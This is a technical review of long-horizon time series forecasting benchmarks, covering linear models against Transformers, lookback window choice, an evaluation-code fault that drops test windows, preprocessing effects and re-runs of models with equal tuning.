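Researchers split each dataset in time order. For ETT, they train on 12 months, validate on the next four and test on the four after that. For the others, they use 70 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. They then standardise every channel:

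$$z_t=\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training period. The models forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps from origins one step apart, and papers report MSE and MAE on the standardised values, often averaged over the four horizons. A model that always forecast the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. As with MASE, large series no longer dominate the score, and the errors have no unit such as kilowatt-hours.

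A horizon of 720 steps covers 30 days of hourly data but only five days of weather readings. Long horizons also leave little independent test data. Four months of hourly ETT readings contain about 2,000 test windows of 720 steps, but only four of them fit without overlapping, and Exchange has room for only two.

The eight datasets cover energy, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. Five are about electricity, and four of those are ETT datasets, so a model that suits electrical load can rank first on most of the benchmark. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) describe the field as a game of marginal error reductions on a few datasets.

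Exchange is the dataset on which the naive forecast beat Autoformer. It has no daily or weekly cycle and behaves much like a random walk. Suppose each daily change has variance $s^2$ and is unrelated to the changes before it. After $h$ days, the last known value is wrong by the sum of $h$ changes, so its expected squared error is $hs^2$. Averaged over a horizon of $H$ days, the expected MSE is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}hs^2=\frac{(H+1)\,s^2}{2}.$$

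The MSE of repeating the last value should therefore grow by a factor of 337/97, or about 3.5, between horizons of 96 and 336 days. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, measured 0.081 and 0.305, a factor of 3.8. On such data, almost every pattern a model learns from past movements is due to chance, and using it adds error. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, fitted linear models to Exchange, and none beat repeating the last value. The best had an MSE of 0.084 at 96 days, against 0.081 for the last value, and 0.916 at 720 days, against 0.810.

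### One linear layer against five Transformers

Early papers on long-horizon Transformers compared them with models that forecast one step, feed the forecast back in as input and repeat. Errors accumulate over hundreds of such steps. The Transformers mostly avoided this by producing the whole horizon at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the reported gain came from this difference and not from attention. To test the idea, they built the simplest model that forecasts all steps together:

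$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad \hat{y}_h=\sum_{j=1}^{L}W_{hj}\,x_j .$$

$\mathbf{x}$ holds the last $L$ values of one channel, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ holds the next $H$ forecasts, and $W$ is an $H\times L$ weight matrix. Every channel uses the same matrix, so the model is global and channel-independent. DLinear, the best-known variant, first computes a moving average over 25 steps, applies one matrix to this trend and another to the remainder, and adds the two results. NLinear subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast. With 96 input steps and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer, the strongest of the five Transformers in the comparison.

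| Dataset | Horizon | DLinear MSE | FEDformer MSE | Last value MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | **0.140** | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Electricity | 720 | **0.203** | 0.246 | 1.647 |
| Traffic | 96 | **0.410** | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Traffic | 720 | **0.466** | 0.626 | 2.811 |
| Weather | 96 | **0.176** | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1 | 96 | **0.375** | 0.376 | 1.295 |
| Exchange | 96 | **0.081** | 0.148 | **0.081** |

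Zeng and colleagues report gains of 20 to 50 percent in most cases. They calculate these percentages from the best of three linear variants in each row, which slightly favors the linear models. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, for example, DLinear had a higher error than FEDformer (0.605 against 0.463), but NLinear's was 0.394.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* also reports a test in which the input values were shuffled at random before each forecast. On Exchange, shuffling left the error of the three Transformers almost unchanged and raised the linear model's by 27 percent, so the Transformers had made little or no use of the order of the values. On ETTh1, which has a daily cycle, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73 percent and the linear model's by 81 percent.

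In the main comparison, the linear models received 336 input steps and the Transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues defended this with a test of input lengths from 24 to 720 steps, in which the linear models improved with longer input while the Transformers stayed level or got worse. The choice still affects the comparison, because in another of their experiments a plain linear model did worse than FEDformer on ETTh1 when both had 96 input steps. Its MSE was 0.400 against FEDformer's 0.376 at horizon 96, and 0.515 against 0.506 at horizon 720.

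That result concerned the Transformers of 2022, and PatchTST and later models make better use of long input. Ait Yahia and colleagues reprint a comparison by PhaseFormer's developers, who gave every model 720 input steps. PhaseFormer is a small attention-based model from 2026. Averaged over the four horizons on Traffic, it had an MSE of 0.386, PatchTST 0.394 and the best of three linear models 0.410. On Electricity, the best linear model scored 0.167 and PatchTST 0.169, and on ETTh1 the best linear model scored 0.404 and PatchTST 0.420. Recent Transformers therefore have a clear lead on Traffic and little or none on several other datasets. PhaseFormer's developers ran the rival models themselves, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

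### Linear models without training

New linear models kept appearing after DLinear, and their developers credited each small gain to a design idea. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that most of these models can produce the same forecasts. For DLinear, the proof takes one line. A moving average is itself a matrix $D$ applied to the input, so with weights $B$ for the remainder and $C$ for the trend, the forecast is

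$$B(\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{x})+C D\mathbf{x}=(B-BD+CD)\,\mathbf{x}.$$

DLinear's forecast is a single matrix times $\mathbf{x}$, and that matrix can be any $W$, since setting $B=C=W$ gives it. DLinear therefore has twice as many parameters as a single linear layer but can produce only the same forecasts. NLinear is slightly more restricted because each row of its combined matrix must sum to one, so if every input value rises by 5, its forecasts also rise by 5.

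Linear models with squared error also don't need gradual training. If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs (with a 1 added to each to allow for a constant) and the columns of $Y$ are the values that followed, the weights with the lowest training error are

$$W^{*}=YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Toner and Darlow solved for the linear models' weights directly and report that this beat the trained versions in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon. The margins were mostly tiny, such as 0.385 against DLinear's 0.387 on Traffic at horizon 96. On Exchange at horizon 720, the direct solution was much worse, at 1.392 against 0.929, because an exact fit to past exchange rates also fits their noise, which stopping training early limits. Differences between linear variants in the third decimal place therefore mostly reflect how the models were trained.

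Ait Yahia and colleagues show that a linear model needs few weights to forecast the hourly datasets. They forecast each hour of the day only from the same hour on the previous 30 days, using the same weights for all 24 hours. A 30-day forecast then needs 30 × 30 = 900 weights instead of the 518,400 in a full matrix. On ETTh1, the MSE was 0.426 with 900 weights and 0.434 with the full matrix, while a seasonal naive forecast with a daily season scored 0.655. On Traffic, the MSE was 0.451 with 900 weights and 0.449 with the full matrix. The smaller model fails on Weather, where daily cycles are less dominant, and on Exchange, which has no daily cycle. According to *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, carefully tuned linear regression also beats iTransformer and the pretrained Chronos Base on GIFT-Eval, a newer and broader benchmark.

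### Ninety-six steps for every model

Many later papers removed the difference in input length by giving every model 96 steps. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, call this choice arbitrary. In an earlier version of the paper, they credit iTransformer's developers with making it popular. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to another neural model, TimesNet, whose developers had already given all models 96 steps in 2023, citing fairness.

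A window of 96 steps covers four days of hourly data, so a model that reads only those values cannot compare this Monday with last Monday. On ten-minute weather data it covers 16 hours, less than one daily cycle. A linear model gets information about the cycle only from its input and its fixed weights, so a short window makes it much less accurate. Ait Yahia and colleagues measured the effect for CycleNet-Linear, which adds a learned daily or weekly pattern to a linear layer. On Traffic, its average MSE fell from 0.486 with 96 input steps to 0.406 with 720. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the PhaseFormer comparison on the same dataset. A longer input isn't always better, though, and on ETTh1 CycleNet-Linear did best with 336 steps.

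Brigato and colleagues tested how the fixed input window affects DLinear as a baseline. On Weather at horizon 96, tuning lowered its MSE from 0.198 with the common default settings to 0.168, a drop of 15 percent. The search covered the learning rate as well as input lengths from 96 to 512 steps, so the input length may not account for the whole gain. Other papers had already published similar figures, about 0.196 with the shared settings and 0.176 with tuning. Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear models underfit when the input is short, but papers kept reporting DLinear results with 96-step inputs. Toner and Darlow's version of DLinear scored lower still, at 0.145, under their own set-up.

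The drop from 0.198 to 0.168 is large for this task. When Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned ten model variants on it, eight scored between 0.150 and 0.158. A new model can therefore seem to beat DLinear easily when most of the margin comes from the input window its developers chose for DLinear.

### Tuning the window for each model

Abdelmalak and colleagues treated the lookback window as a hyperparameter, choosing from 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps. For each combination of model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials of an automatic search, chose the settings with the lowest validation MSE and averaged the test results over five random seeds.

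They also compared channel-independent models with channel-dependent ones, which read several channels together. They built both versions of four architectures: PatchTST; Crossformer, which applies attention across time and then across channels; and TSMixer and TimeMixer, which use fully connected layers instead of attention. To make Crossformer channel-independent, for example, they removed the attention across channels. They added DLinear, which is channel-independent, and iTransformer, which is channel-dependent.

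The models ran on seven standard datasets (all those above except Exchange) and on six simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum and the Lorenz equations, a simple model of air convection. The systems' equations link the variables directly, and their motion is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. The table gives each variant's average rank among the ten, where 1 is best.

| Model | Reads other channels | Standard datasets | Simulated systems |
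|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | No | **2.14** | 5.17 |
| PatchTST | Yes | 5.43 | 5.67 |
| TSMixer | No | 2.71 | 8.83 |
| TSMixer | Yes | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Crossformer | No | 7.29 | 2.50 |
| Crossformer | Yes | 8.14 | **1.50** |
| TimeMixer | No | 5.29 | 5.50 |
| TimeMixer | Yes | 6.57 | 3.30 |
| iTransformer | Yes | 5.86 | 5.17 |
| DLinear | No | 5.43 | 9.83 |

The channel-independent version won 21 of the 28 pairings on the standard datasets, but the channel-dependent version won 18 of 24 on the simulated systems. Whether reading other channels seems to help or hurt therefore depends on which group of datasets a researcher tests on.

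The ranks on the standard datasets are less reliable than they look. PatchTST took first place on ETTh1, Electricity and Traffic, but its scores on the last two come from the TimeMixer paper, which tuned the window with a different search from the 20-trial one. On Traffic, the scores for PatchTST and TimeMixer are identical at all four horizons, which suggests a copying error. DLinear's MSE on Weather is listed as 0.374 at horizon 96 and 0.210 at horizon 192, although a forecast twice as long should be harder. Replacing 0.374 with the 0.168 from Brigato and colleagues would move DLinear from ninth to fourth place on Weather and its average rank from 5.43 to about 4.7. PatchTST would probably stay first, but the gaps below it are unreliable.

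The results on the simulated systems also give less support to channel dependence than the paper claims. Crossformer came second there even without reading other channels. Averaged over the six systems, its channel-independent version had a 21 percent lower error than channel-independent PatchTST, and adding the other channels cut the error by only another 4 percent. Most of Crossformer's advantage over PatchTST must therefore come from something else in its design or tuning. The other channels may add little because in a deterministic system the past of one variable already carries information about the others.

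### A test for links between channels

To find out why the two groups of datasets favour different models, Abdelmalak and colleagues used a test devised by the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether the past of one channel helps to predict another channel, once the forecaster already knows that other channel's own past. The test fits two linear regressions. One predicts a channel from its own last $L$ values, and the other adds the last $L$ values of a second channel. With $\text{SSR}$ as the sum of squared errors, $N$ as the number of observations and $k$ as the number of coefficients in the larger regression, the test computes

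$$F=\frac{(\text{SSR}_{\text{own}}-\text{SSR}_{\text{both}})/L}{\text{SSR}_{\text{both}}/(N-k)}.$$

An $F$ near 1 means that the second channel reduces the error no more than unrelated numbers would. A large $F$ means that the channel carries useful information, but not that it physically causes anything.

| Past values used | Standard datasets: average $F$ | Pairs with a significant link | Simulated systems: average $F$ | Pairs with a significant link |
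|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 61% | 335.21 | 73% |
| 96 | 1.40 | 45% | 88.50 | 68% |
| 192 | 1.23 | 27% | 35.29 | 63% |

Chance alone would produce a significant link in about 5 percent of pairs, so the channels of the standard datasets are related. But the links are weak, and a model with a long record of one channel gains little from the others. Consistent with this, tuning selected a window of 96 steps for channel-independent models only 11 percent of the time, while it selected 96 or 192 steps for channel-dependent models in 55 percent of cases. This preference for short windows is mild, since random choice among five lengths would select one of those two 40 percent of the time. Still, a fixed window of 96 steps holds back channel-independent models more often, which makes reading other channels look more useful than it is.

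The test detects only linear links between pairs of channels, and Abdelmalak and colleagues ran it on only the first 1,000 steps of each dataset, which is one week of Weather. With 192 past values, the larger regression fits 385 coefficients to about 800 observations, so the test misses weak links more easily, which may explain part of the fall from 61 to 27 percent. The simulated systems also have no measurement noise, which pushes $F$ up. Real datasets seldom resemble them. Of 40 from a large public archive, only six had an average $F$ above 10. Channel-dependent models may well help on some real data, but this study shows a benefit only for simulated physics.

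### Equal input or the best input

Fixing the window means that differences in error come from how the models use the input and not from how much of it they receive. It also saves computation, because each extra window length requires more training runs and attention is computationally demanding on long inputs. Several of the models that Abdelmalak and colleagues ran on Traffic exceeded the available memory. A short window is also the right test when only a short record exists, as for a newly built house.

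But the standard datasets contain years of history, and no forecaster would ignore most of it. One of the main strengths of a linear model is that it can process a long history with little computation, and a limit of 96 steps removes this advantage. The limit also favors the Transformers of 2022, which were suited to inputs of that length.

Tuning is fair only if every model gets the same effort. Abdelmalak and colleagues mention that the developers of a method called IRPA tried windows of 480 to 3,600 steps for their own model but left all baselines at 96. Giving every model the same number of trials doesn't fully solve this. Twenty trials are plenty for DLinear, which has little to tune besides its window and learning rate, but they cover only a small part of Crossformer's settings. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes 30 trials for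 each dataset and horizon, with windows of 96, 336 or 512 steps. *SteerCast* (2026), a method that uses similar past windows to steer a forecasting model, has separate results tables for fixed and varied windows.

Someone choosing a model for use should tune the length of its input window, since the model will run with the best one. For comparing two designs, it is more informative to plot each one's error against input length, as Zeng and colleagues did. If one model has lower error at 96, 336 and 720 steps, the choice of window cannot explain its lead. The plot also shows whether the curves cross, which results at a single length cannot show.

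## Test windows dropped by the code, and other effects of preprocessing

Most papers report the input length, so readers can see when two models received different amounts of history. Other choices appear only in the evaluation code. One of them, in code that many teams inherited from Informer, left part of the test period out of published scores for years.

### How the batch size decides which windows count

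Researchers use only the first 14,400 of the 17,420 hours in each hourly ETT dataset, which is 20 months of 30 days, so the four test months hold 2,880 hours. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2024) reports lengths and split ratios that match these figures.

A test window is one forecast task. Window 1 asks for test hours 1 to 720, window 2 for hours 2 to 721, and so on until the last window ends at hour 2,880. The input for the early windows comes from the validation period, so the lookback uses up no test hours. With horizon $H$, the number of windows is

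$$N=2880-H+1,$$

which is 2,161 for $H=720$.

A graphics processor handles many windows at once, so the program groups them in time order into batches. With a batch size of 32, the 2,161 windows fill 67 batches, with 17 windows left over. If the "drop last" setting is on, the program discards the incomplete final batch, which holds the latest windows in the test period, and the published score is the average over the other 2,144. With a batch size of 512, the program fills four batches and discards 113 windows, or 5.2 percent. Only the discarded windows cover the last 113 hours of the test period, so those hours don't count toward the score.

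The loss is the remainder when $N$ is divided by the batch size, so it changes irregularly with the horizon:

| Horizon | Windows | Lost at batch size 32 | Lost at 128 | Lost at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 97 | 225 (8.1%) |
| 336 | 2,545 | 17 | 113 | 497 (19.5%) |
| 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 (5.2%) |

Larger datasets lose a smaller share of their test windows. The 15-minute ETT data have 10,801 windows at horizon 720, and a batch size of 512 discards 49 of them. Exchange has only 798 windows at that horizon, and the same batch size would discard 286, more than a third.

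Programmers had a reason for the setting. *XCTFormer* (2026), which introduces a neural forecasting model, explains that older code used it to keep all batches the same size. If the code keeps the short batch but averages the batch errors equally, it creates a new fault. In the example with 67 full batches, the last 17 windows would count for 1/68 of the score, almost twice their proper share of 17/2,161. The remedy is to weight the error of each batch $b$ by its number of windows $n_b$:

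$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} n_b\,\text{MSE}_b .$$

### What the missing windows did to the scores

Qiu and colleagues tested three models on ETTh2 with "drop last" switched on, changing only the batch size. They do not say whether the scores are MSE or MAE. The scores are consistent with a horizon of 336, which they use to illustrate the fault. At 720 steps, batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 would all discard the same windows and give identical results.

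| Batch size | Windows lost at horizon 336 | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | **0.4120** |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | **0.4084** |
| 64 | 49 | **0.3999** | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | **0.3750** | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | **0.3561** | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.3483** | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17 percent between the top and bottom rows, although its forecasts are the same. The end of this test period is unusually hard to forecast. Given these averages, PatchTST's error on the last 113 windows must be about 1.4, nearly four times its error on the rest.

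Qiu and colleagues object to dropping windows unless all methods use the same strategy, but their results show that a shared batch size is not enough for a fair comparison. FEDformer is the most accurate model when the test includes all windows, but PatchTST is the most accurate at batch sizes of 64 and above. Using different batch sizes makes the comparison worse. A paper that ran PatchTST at a batch size of 512 and FEDformer at 32 would report a 15 percent lead for PatchTST, even though it is slightly less accurate than FEDformer on the full test.

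This is one dataset at one horizon, and the effect would be much smaller on Traffic or Electricity. But four of the eight datasets usually used are ETT datasets, and papers claim progress on them based on differences in the third decimal place.

### Where the fault remains

The developers of FITS, a small linear model that works on the frequencies in a series, published a warning about the fault. Many teams have since corrected their code. The tests in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), *K²VAE* (2025) and *Aurora* (2025) ran with "drop last" switched off. The Time-Series-Library, a widely used code collection, still had the setting when Qiu and colleagues examined it but now keeps every window.

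Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 models or groups of models in September 2026. Six still discard the last incomplete batch of test windows by default: RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. S-Mamba has the same setting but tests one window at a time, so it loses nothing. The xPatch developers keep the setting to match the published scores of rival models, and point readers to separate results without it.

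Old scores also survive because researchers copy them. *XCTFormer* weights its batches correctly but takes many baseline scores from earlier papers, and correcting new code does not change those scores. Copying can affect rankings, as with SparseTSF, a linear model with fewer than 1,000 parameters. Its developers reported an average MSE of 0.394 on ETTh1 with 720 input steps, computed before they fixed the fault. When PhaseFormer's developers ran the same model, they got 0.406, against 0.403 for their own. The two SparseTSF runs may differ in more than the missing windows, but a table that mixed the old score with new ones would rank SparseTSF ahead of PhaseFormer. SparseTSF's developers have published tables from before and after the fix, so readers can use the corrected scores.

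### TFB: one pipeline for every method

Qiu and colleagues built TFB (Time Series Forecasting Benchmark) to evaluate every model with the same code. A researcher supplies only the model. TFB then splits and scales the data, runs either a fixed-origin or a rolling-origin test without discarding any batches, computes up to eight error measures and records the settings. It accepts statistical methods, which it refits at each origin, and neural networks, which it trains once.

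The benchmark has 25 multichannel datasets from ten fields, including stock markets, banking, health and web traffic. It also has 8,068 single series, which Qiu and colleagues selected from 16 public collections to be as varied as possible. In 2024, none of the other multichannel forecasting benchmarks they examined included statistical methods.

Some older methods did surprisingly well. Vector autoregression, which predicts every channel from the recent values of all channels, had the lowest MAE when forecasting NASDAQ stock data 24 days ahead, at 0.462 against 0.522 for NLinear, the best of the neural and linear models. It no longer led at 48 days. On wind-power data, linear regression had a lower MAE than every neural network at all four horizons. It also ranked first on 929 of the 8,068 single series, more than any other method.

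TFB's results countered the habit of leaving older methods out of comparisons, but they do not show that older methods are generally better. Linear regression's forecasts diverged on a few series, so its average MASE was in the billions, while TimesNet had the best average. The networks were also at a disadvantage, because TFB trained a separate one on each series and gave it an input only 1.25 times as long as the horizon. Earlier competitions had shown that networks do better when they are trained on many series at once.

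A shared pipeline also cannot guarantee that each method inside it is well set up. TFB's linear regression did far worse on several datasets than other linear models that forecast the same values:

| Dataset, 96 steps ahead | Linear regression in TFB | DLinear in TFB | Linear map fitted by Ait Yahia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
| Weather | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
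| Traffic | 0.799 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| Electricity | 0.731 | 0.140 | 0.133 |

The figures are MSE. The gap is largest on datasets with hundreds of channels, so a likely cause is that TFB's version fitted weights for all channels together, which means far too many weights to estimate from the data. A reader of the table would conclude that linear regression fails on electricity data, when only this version does.

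TFB also leaves out the naive forecast, whose MSE of 0.081 on Exchange at 96 steps is slightly better than TFB's best, 0.082. Qiu and colleagues tried up to eight sets of hyperparameters for each method and kept the best result, but the paper does not say whether they chose it by validation or test error.

The advice to include older methods has had less effect than the warning about batches. Ait Yahia and colleagues report that papers on the long-horizon datasets still rarely include ARIMA or exponential smoothing, and almost never include a seasonal naive forecast.

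### Scaling and normalisation

Two teams that test on identical windows can still report different errors if they prepare the data differently. The long-horizon benchmark computes errors on standardised values, so its MSE is the MSE in original units divided by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the training period. If one team estimates $\sigma$ as 2.0 from the training period and another estimates it as 2.2 from the whole series, the second team's MSE will be 17 percent lower for the same forecasts. The second team's scaling also uses information from the test period.

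Many recent models contain a second scaling step. Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, rescales every input window by that window's own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and reverses the step after forecasting:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}=\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=\sigma_x\,f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})+\mu_x .$$

Suppose a house used about 10 kWh a day during training and now uses 18, 20 and 22 on three successive days. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalized inputs to the network $f$ are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the network outputs 0.5, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.63 + 20 = 20.8 kWh. The network therefore never receives a usage level that was absent from training.

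PatchTST uses RevIN and Informer does not, so comparing them tests normalisation as well as their attention designs. The importance of normalisation depends on the data. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, the SparseTSF paper reported that it mattered on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but had little effect on Electricity and Traffic.

### Sixteen ways to prepare the same series

Newer benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval and TSFM-Bench also run statistical methods alongside neural networks. However, they still do little more than scale the data beforehand, as Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) point out in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* This suits models such as ARIMA and PatchTST, which have a built-in step for handling trends or changes of level, but plain networks have no such step.

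To measure the effect, Galindo Padilha and colleagues switched four transformations on or off, which gives 16 combinations:

- The Box-Cox transformation, $w_t=(x_t^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, or $\ln x_t$ when $\lambda=0$, shrinks large values more than small ones and so evens out fluctuations that grow with the level.
- Seasonal differencing, $w_t=x_t-x_{t-m}$, subtracts the value one season earlier.
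- First differencing, $w_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$, replaces each value with its change.
- Standard scaling is the same standardisation as in the long-horizon benchmark.

Each of these steps can be undone after the forecast. If a series runs 100, 110, 120, a model trained on its changes, 10 and 10, predicts 10, and the program adds this to 120 to get 130. A tree-based model trained on the original values can hardly forecast 130, because its predictions are built from averages of training values.

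The 5.1 million experiments ran 11 models with all 16 preprocessing combinations on about 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series from M4. Hyperparameters stayed fixed. The table compares each model's MASE after scaling alone, the usual benchmark practice, with its MASE under the single combination that worked best for it across all series. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Own treatment of trend or level | Scaling only | Best single combination |
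|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Yes | **2.18** (1) | 2.18 (3) |
| Theta | Yes | 2.22 (2) | 2.22 (6) |
| Chronos-2, trained on artificial series | Yes | 2.29 (3) | **2.09** (1) |
| ARIMA | Yes | 2.30 (4) | 2.20 (4) |
| TimesNet | Yes | 2.54 (5) | 2.45 (9) |
| PatchTST | Yes | 2.66 (6) | 2.48 (10) |
| Linear regression | No | 2.87 (7) | 2.27 (8) |
| XGBoost | No | 3.71 (8) | 2.16 (2) |
| Plain neural network | No | 4.86 (9) | 2.21 (5) |
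| N-BEATS | No | 4.86 (9) | 2.53 (11) |
| Informer | No | 5.51 (11) | 2.25 (7) |

When scaling is the only preprocessing, the six models with built-in handling of trend or level take the top six places. When each model gets a suitable combination of preprocessing steps, XGBoost rises from eighth to second, Informer moves ahead of PatchTST, and the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 3.33 to 0.44. The best combination for XGBoost, Informer and the plain network is first differencing plus scaling.

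The best combinations in the table were chosen by test error, but luck has little influence because each is one choice from 16 for 29,000 series. Luck has much more influence on the study's headline gains of 27 to 87 percent, for which Galindo Padilha and colleagues picked the best of the 16 combinations separately for each series, after seeing the test errors. They acknowledge that every model improves by definition under this rule. If the 16 errors on a series were unrelated random numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the smallest would average 0.5 + 1/17, or about 0.56. That would be a "gain" of 44 percent over the average error of 1, with no real difference between the combinations. Real errors are related, which makes the spurious gain smaller, but models whose forecasts vary a lot between combinations still benefit most. The plain network's rise to the best average rank under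 this rule is therefore weak evidence that it can compete.

The baseline also inflates those percentages. It uses no transformation, and the plain network has a MASE of 31.88. When the researchers trained a separate network on each series, the MASE was 2.94. Much of the baseline's error probably came from training one network on unscaled series of very different sizes, which a careful forecaster would not do.

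Short inputs also limit the study. About five sixths of the series are quarterly, and for these the machine-learning models received only four past values to forecast the next eight. PatchTST divides its input into segments, and four values leave it very little to divide. A longer input might reduce the need for differencing, but the study did not test this.

More preprocessing does not always help. First differencing improved linear regression but raised the error of N-BEATS from 4.65 on untreated data to 5.91. Combining Box-Cox with both kinds of differencing gave linear regression an average MASE of about $10^{37}$, because reversing Box-Cox can turn a moderate error into an enormous one.

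### What a paper needs to publish

If papers had reported the number of scored windows for every dataset and horizon, readers would have spotted the "drop last" fault at once. Anyone can calculate that ETTh1 has 2,161 test windows at a horizon of 720 steps, so a table listing 2,048 would show that 113 are missing. Neupane's check for identical forecast tasks detects missing windows inside the code.

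A paper should state which period supplied the mean and standard deviation for scaling, the units of the reported errors, and the normalisation inside each model, including baselines. Competing models should be allowed to use the same transformations, chosen on validation data. The settings of simple baselines matter as much as those of the new model, as TFB's linear regression shows. When a paper copies scores from another, it should give the source and the version of the evaluation code that produced them.

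Published forecasts would let others recompute everything, but the files can be very large. On Traffic at 720 steps, one model produces about 1.7 billion values. Publishing one error per window and channel instead takes only 2.4 million values, and anyone can use them to average the errors with the proper weights, compare models on the same windows, or check whether the last days of a test period decide the ranking.

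## Fourteen datasets, equal tuning and no consistent winner

Published scores differ in input length, evaluation code and tuning. One team can remove these differences by running every model itself and tuning each one equally. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) did this in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings for eight neural models on 14 datasets. They conclude that no model is consistently the best. Their 2025 preprint reached the same conclusion with five models and more than 3,500 networks. The preprint reports every model's error on every dataset and horizon, so others can check how strong the evidence is.

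### Forty trials per model

The five models in the preprint, DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, led the Time-Series-Library rankings. TimeXer is a Transformer with one attention step across segments of a series and another across channels.

Seven of the datasets belong to the long-horizon benchmark: the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. The other seven are much longer and cover brain activity, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts. Traffic is missing, although it is the dataset on which recent Transformers most clearly outperform linear models.

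For each model, a search program tried 40 combinations of input length (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps), learning rate, number of layers and layer size, and abandoned unpromising ones early. Brigato and colleagues kept the combination with the lowest validation error, retrained the model from three random starting points (seeds), and reported the average and the best test error. The total of more than 3,500 networks is consistent with one search per model and dataset, which would take 2,800 search runs (5 models × 14 datasets × 40 combinations) and 840 final runs (5 models × 14 datasets × 4 horizons × 3 seeds), or 3,640 in all. If so, each model used the same settings at all four horizons on a given dataset.

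Giving every model the same number of trials did not cover their settings equally, as was also true of the 20 trials that Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed. The search tried about a tenth of the 384 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 6) for PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer, whereas DLinear has only 16 combinations.

On the most familiar datasets, the tuning worked about as well as the original developers' tuning. Averaged over the four ETT sets, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.336, against 0.338 in its own paper. iTransformer's MSE fell from a published 0.383 to 0.344, while TimeMixer's rose slightly from 0.333 to 0.349.

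### Claimed wins and measured results

The first column of numbers in the table gives the share of tests in which each model had the lowest MSE in the paper that introduced it. The other columns come from the preprint's re-run.

| Model | Wins in its own paper | Datasets won in the re-run | Average rank of five | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50% | 3 | 3.21 | 0.797 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 3 | 2.93 | 0.738 |
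| TimeMixer | 81% | 3 | 3.00 | 2,408 |
| iTransformer | 33% | 2 | 2.93 | **0.570** |
| TimeXer | 86% | 3 | 2.93 | 0.712 |

TimeMixer's 81 percent is for tuned rivals. With the same settings for every model, its developers reported 94 percent.

In the re-run, all five models have an average rank close to 3, which is what each would have if they were equally good. This is little sign of real progress, although progress could have explained the high win rates in successive papers, since each new model only had to beat older ones.

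Correcting one entry changes the count of datasets won. The preprint's main table lists the same four figures for TimeMixer on Electricity as on ETTm2, which must be a copying error. Another table in the preprint gives TimeMixer's MSE on Electricity as 0.156, the lowest of the five. The published average ranks already agree with the corrected value.

TimeMixer's average of 2,408 comes from a single failure on Exchange at 336 steps, where its MSE averaged 134,815 over the three seeds, although the best seed scored 1.58. One bad training run can distort an average over 14 datasets, but it moves the model down only a few places in one ranking.

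### How a winner can be made

iTransformer's lead in average MSE depends almost entirely on MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings with 64 channels. With all 14 datasets, its average MSE is 0.570 and the next best is TimeXer's 0.712, a lead of 20 percent. Without MotorImagery, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486.

Leaving MotorImagery out isn't more correct, though. iTransformer's MSE there was 1.69 against TimeXer's 3.65, a difference that would matter to anyone who forecasts such signals. The problem is the plain average, which MotorImagery dominates because most models' errors there were more than three times as large as on any other dataset, apart from TimeMixer's failure on Exchange.

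The opposite change, merging datasets, can also produce a winner. iTransformer's developers averaged the four ETT sets into one result, which raised the model's share of wins from 33 to 71 percent. They had a reason to merge the sets, since the four are so similar. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also examines how the choice of datasets can decide which method looks best.

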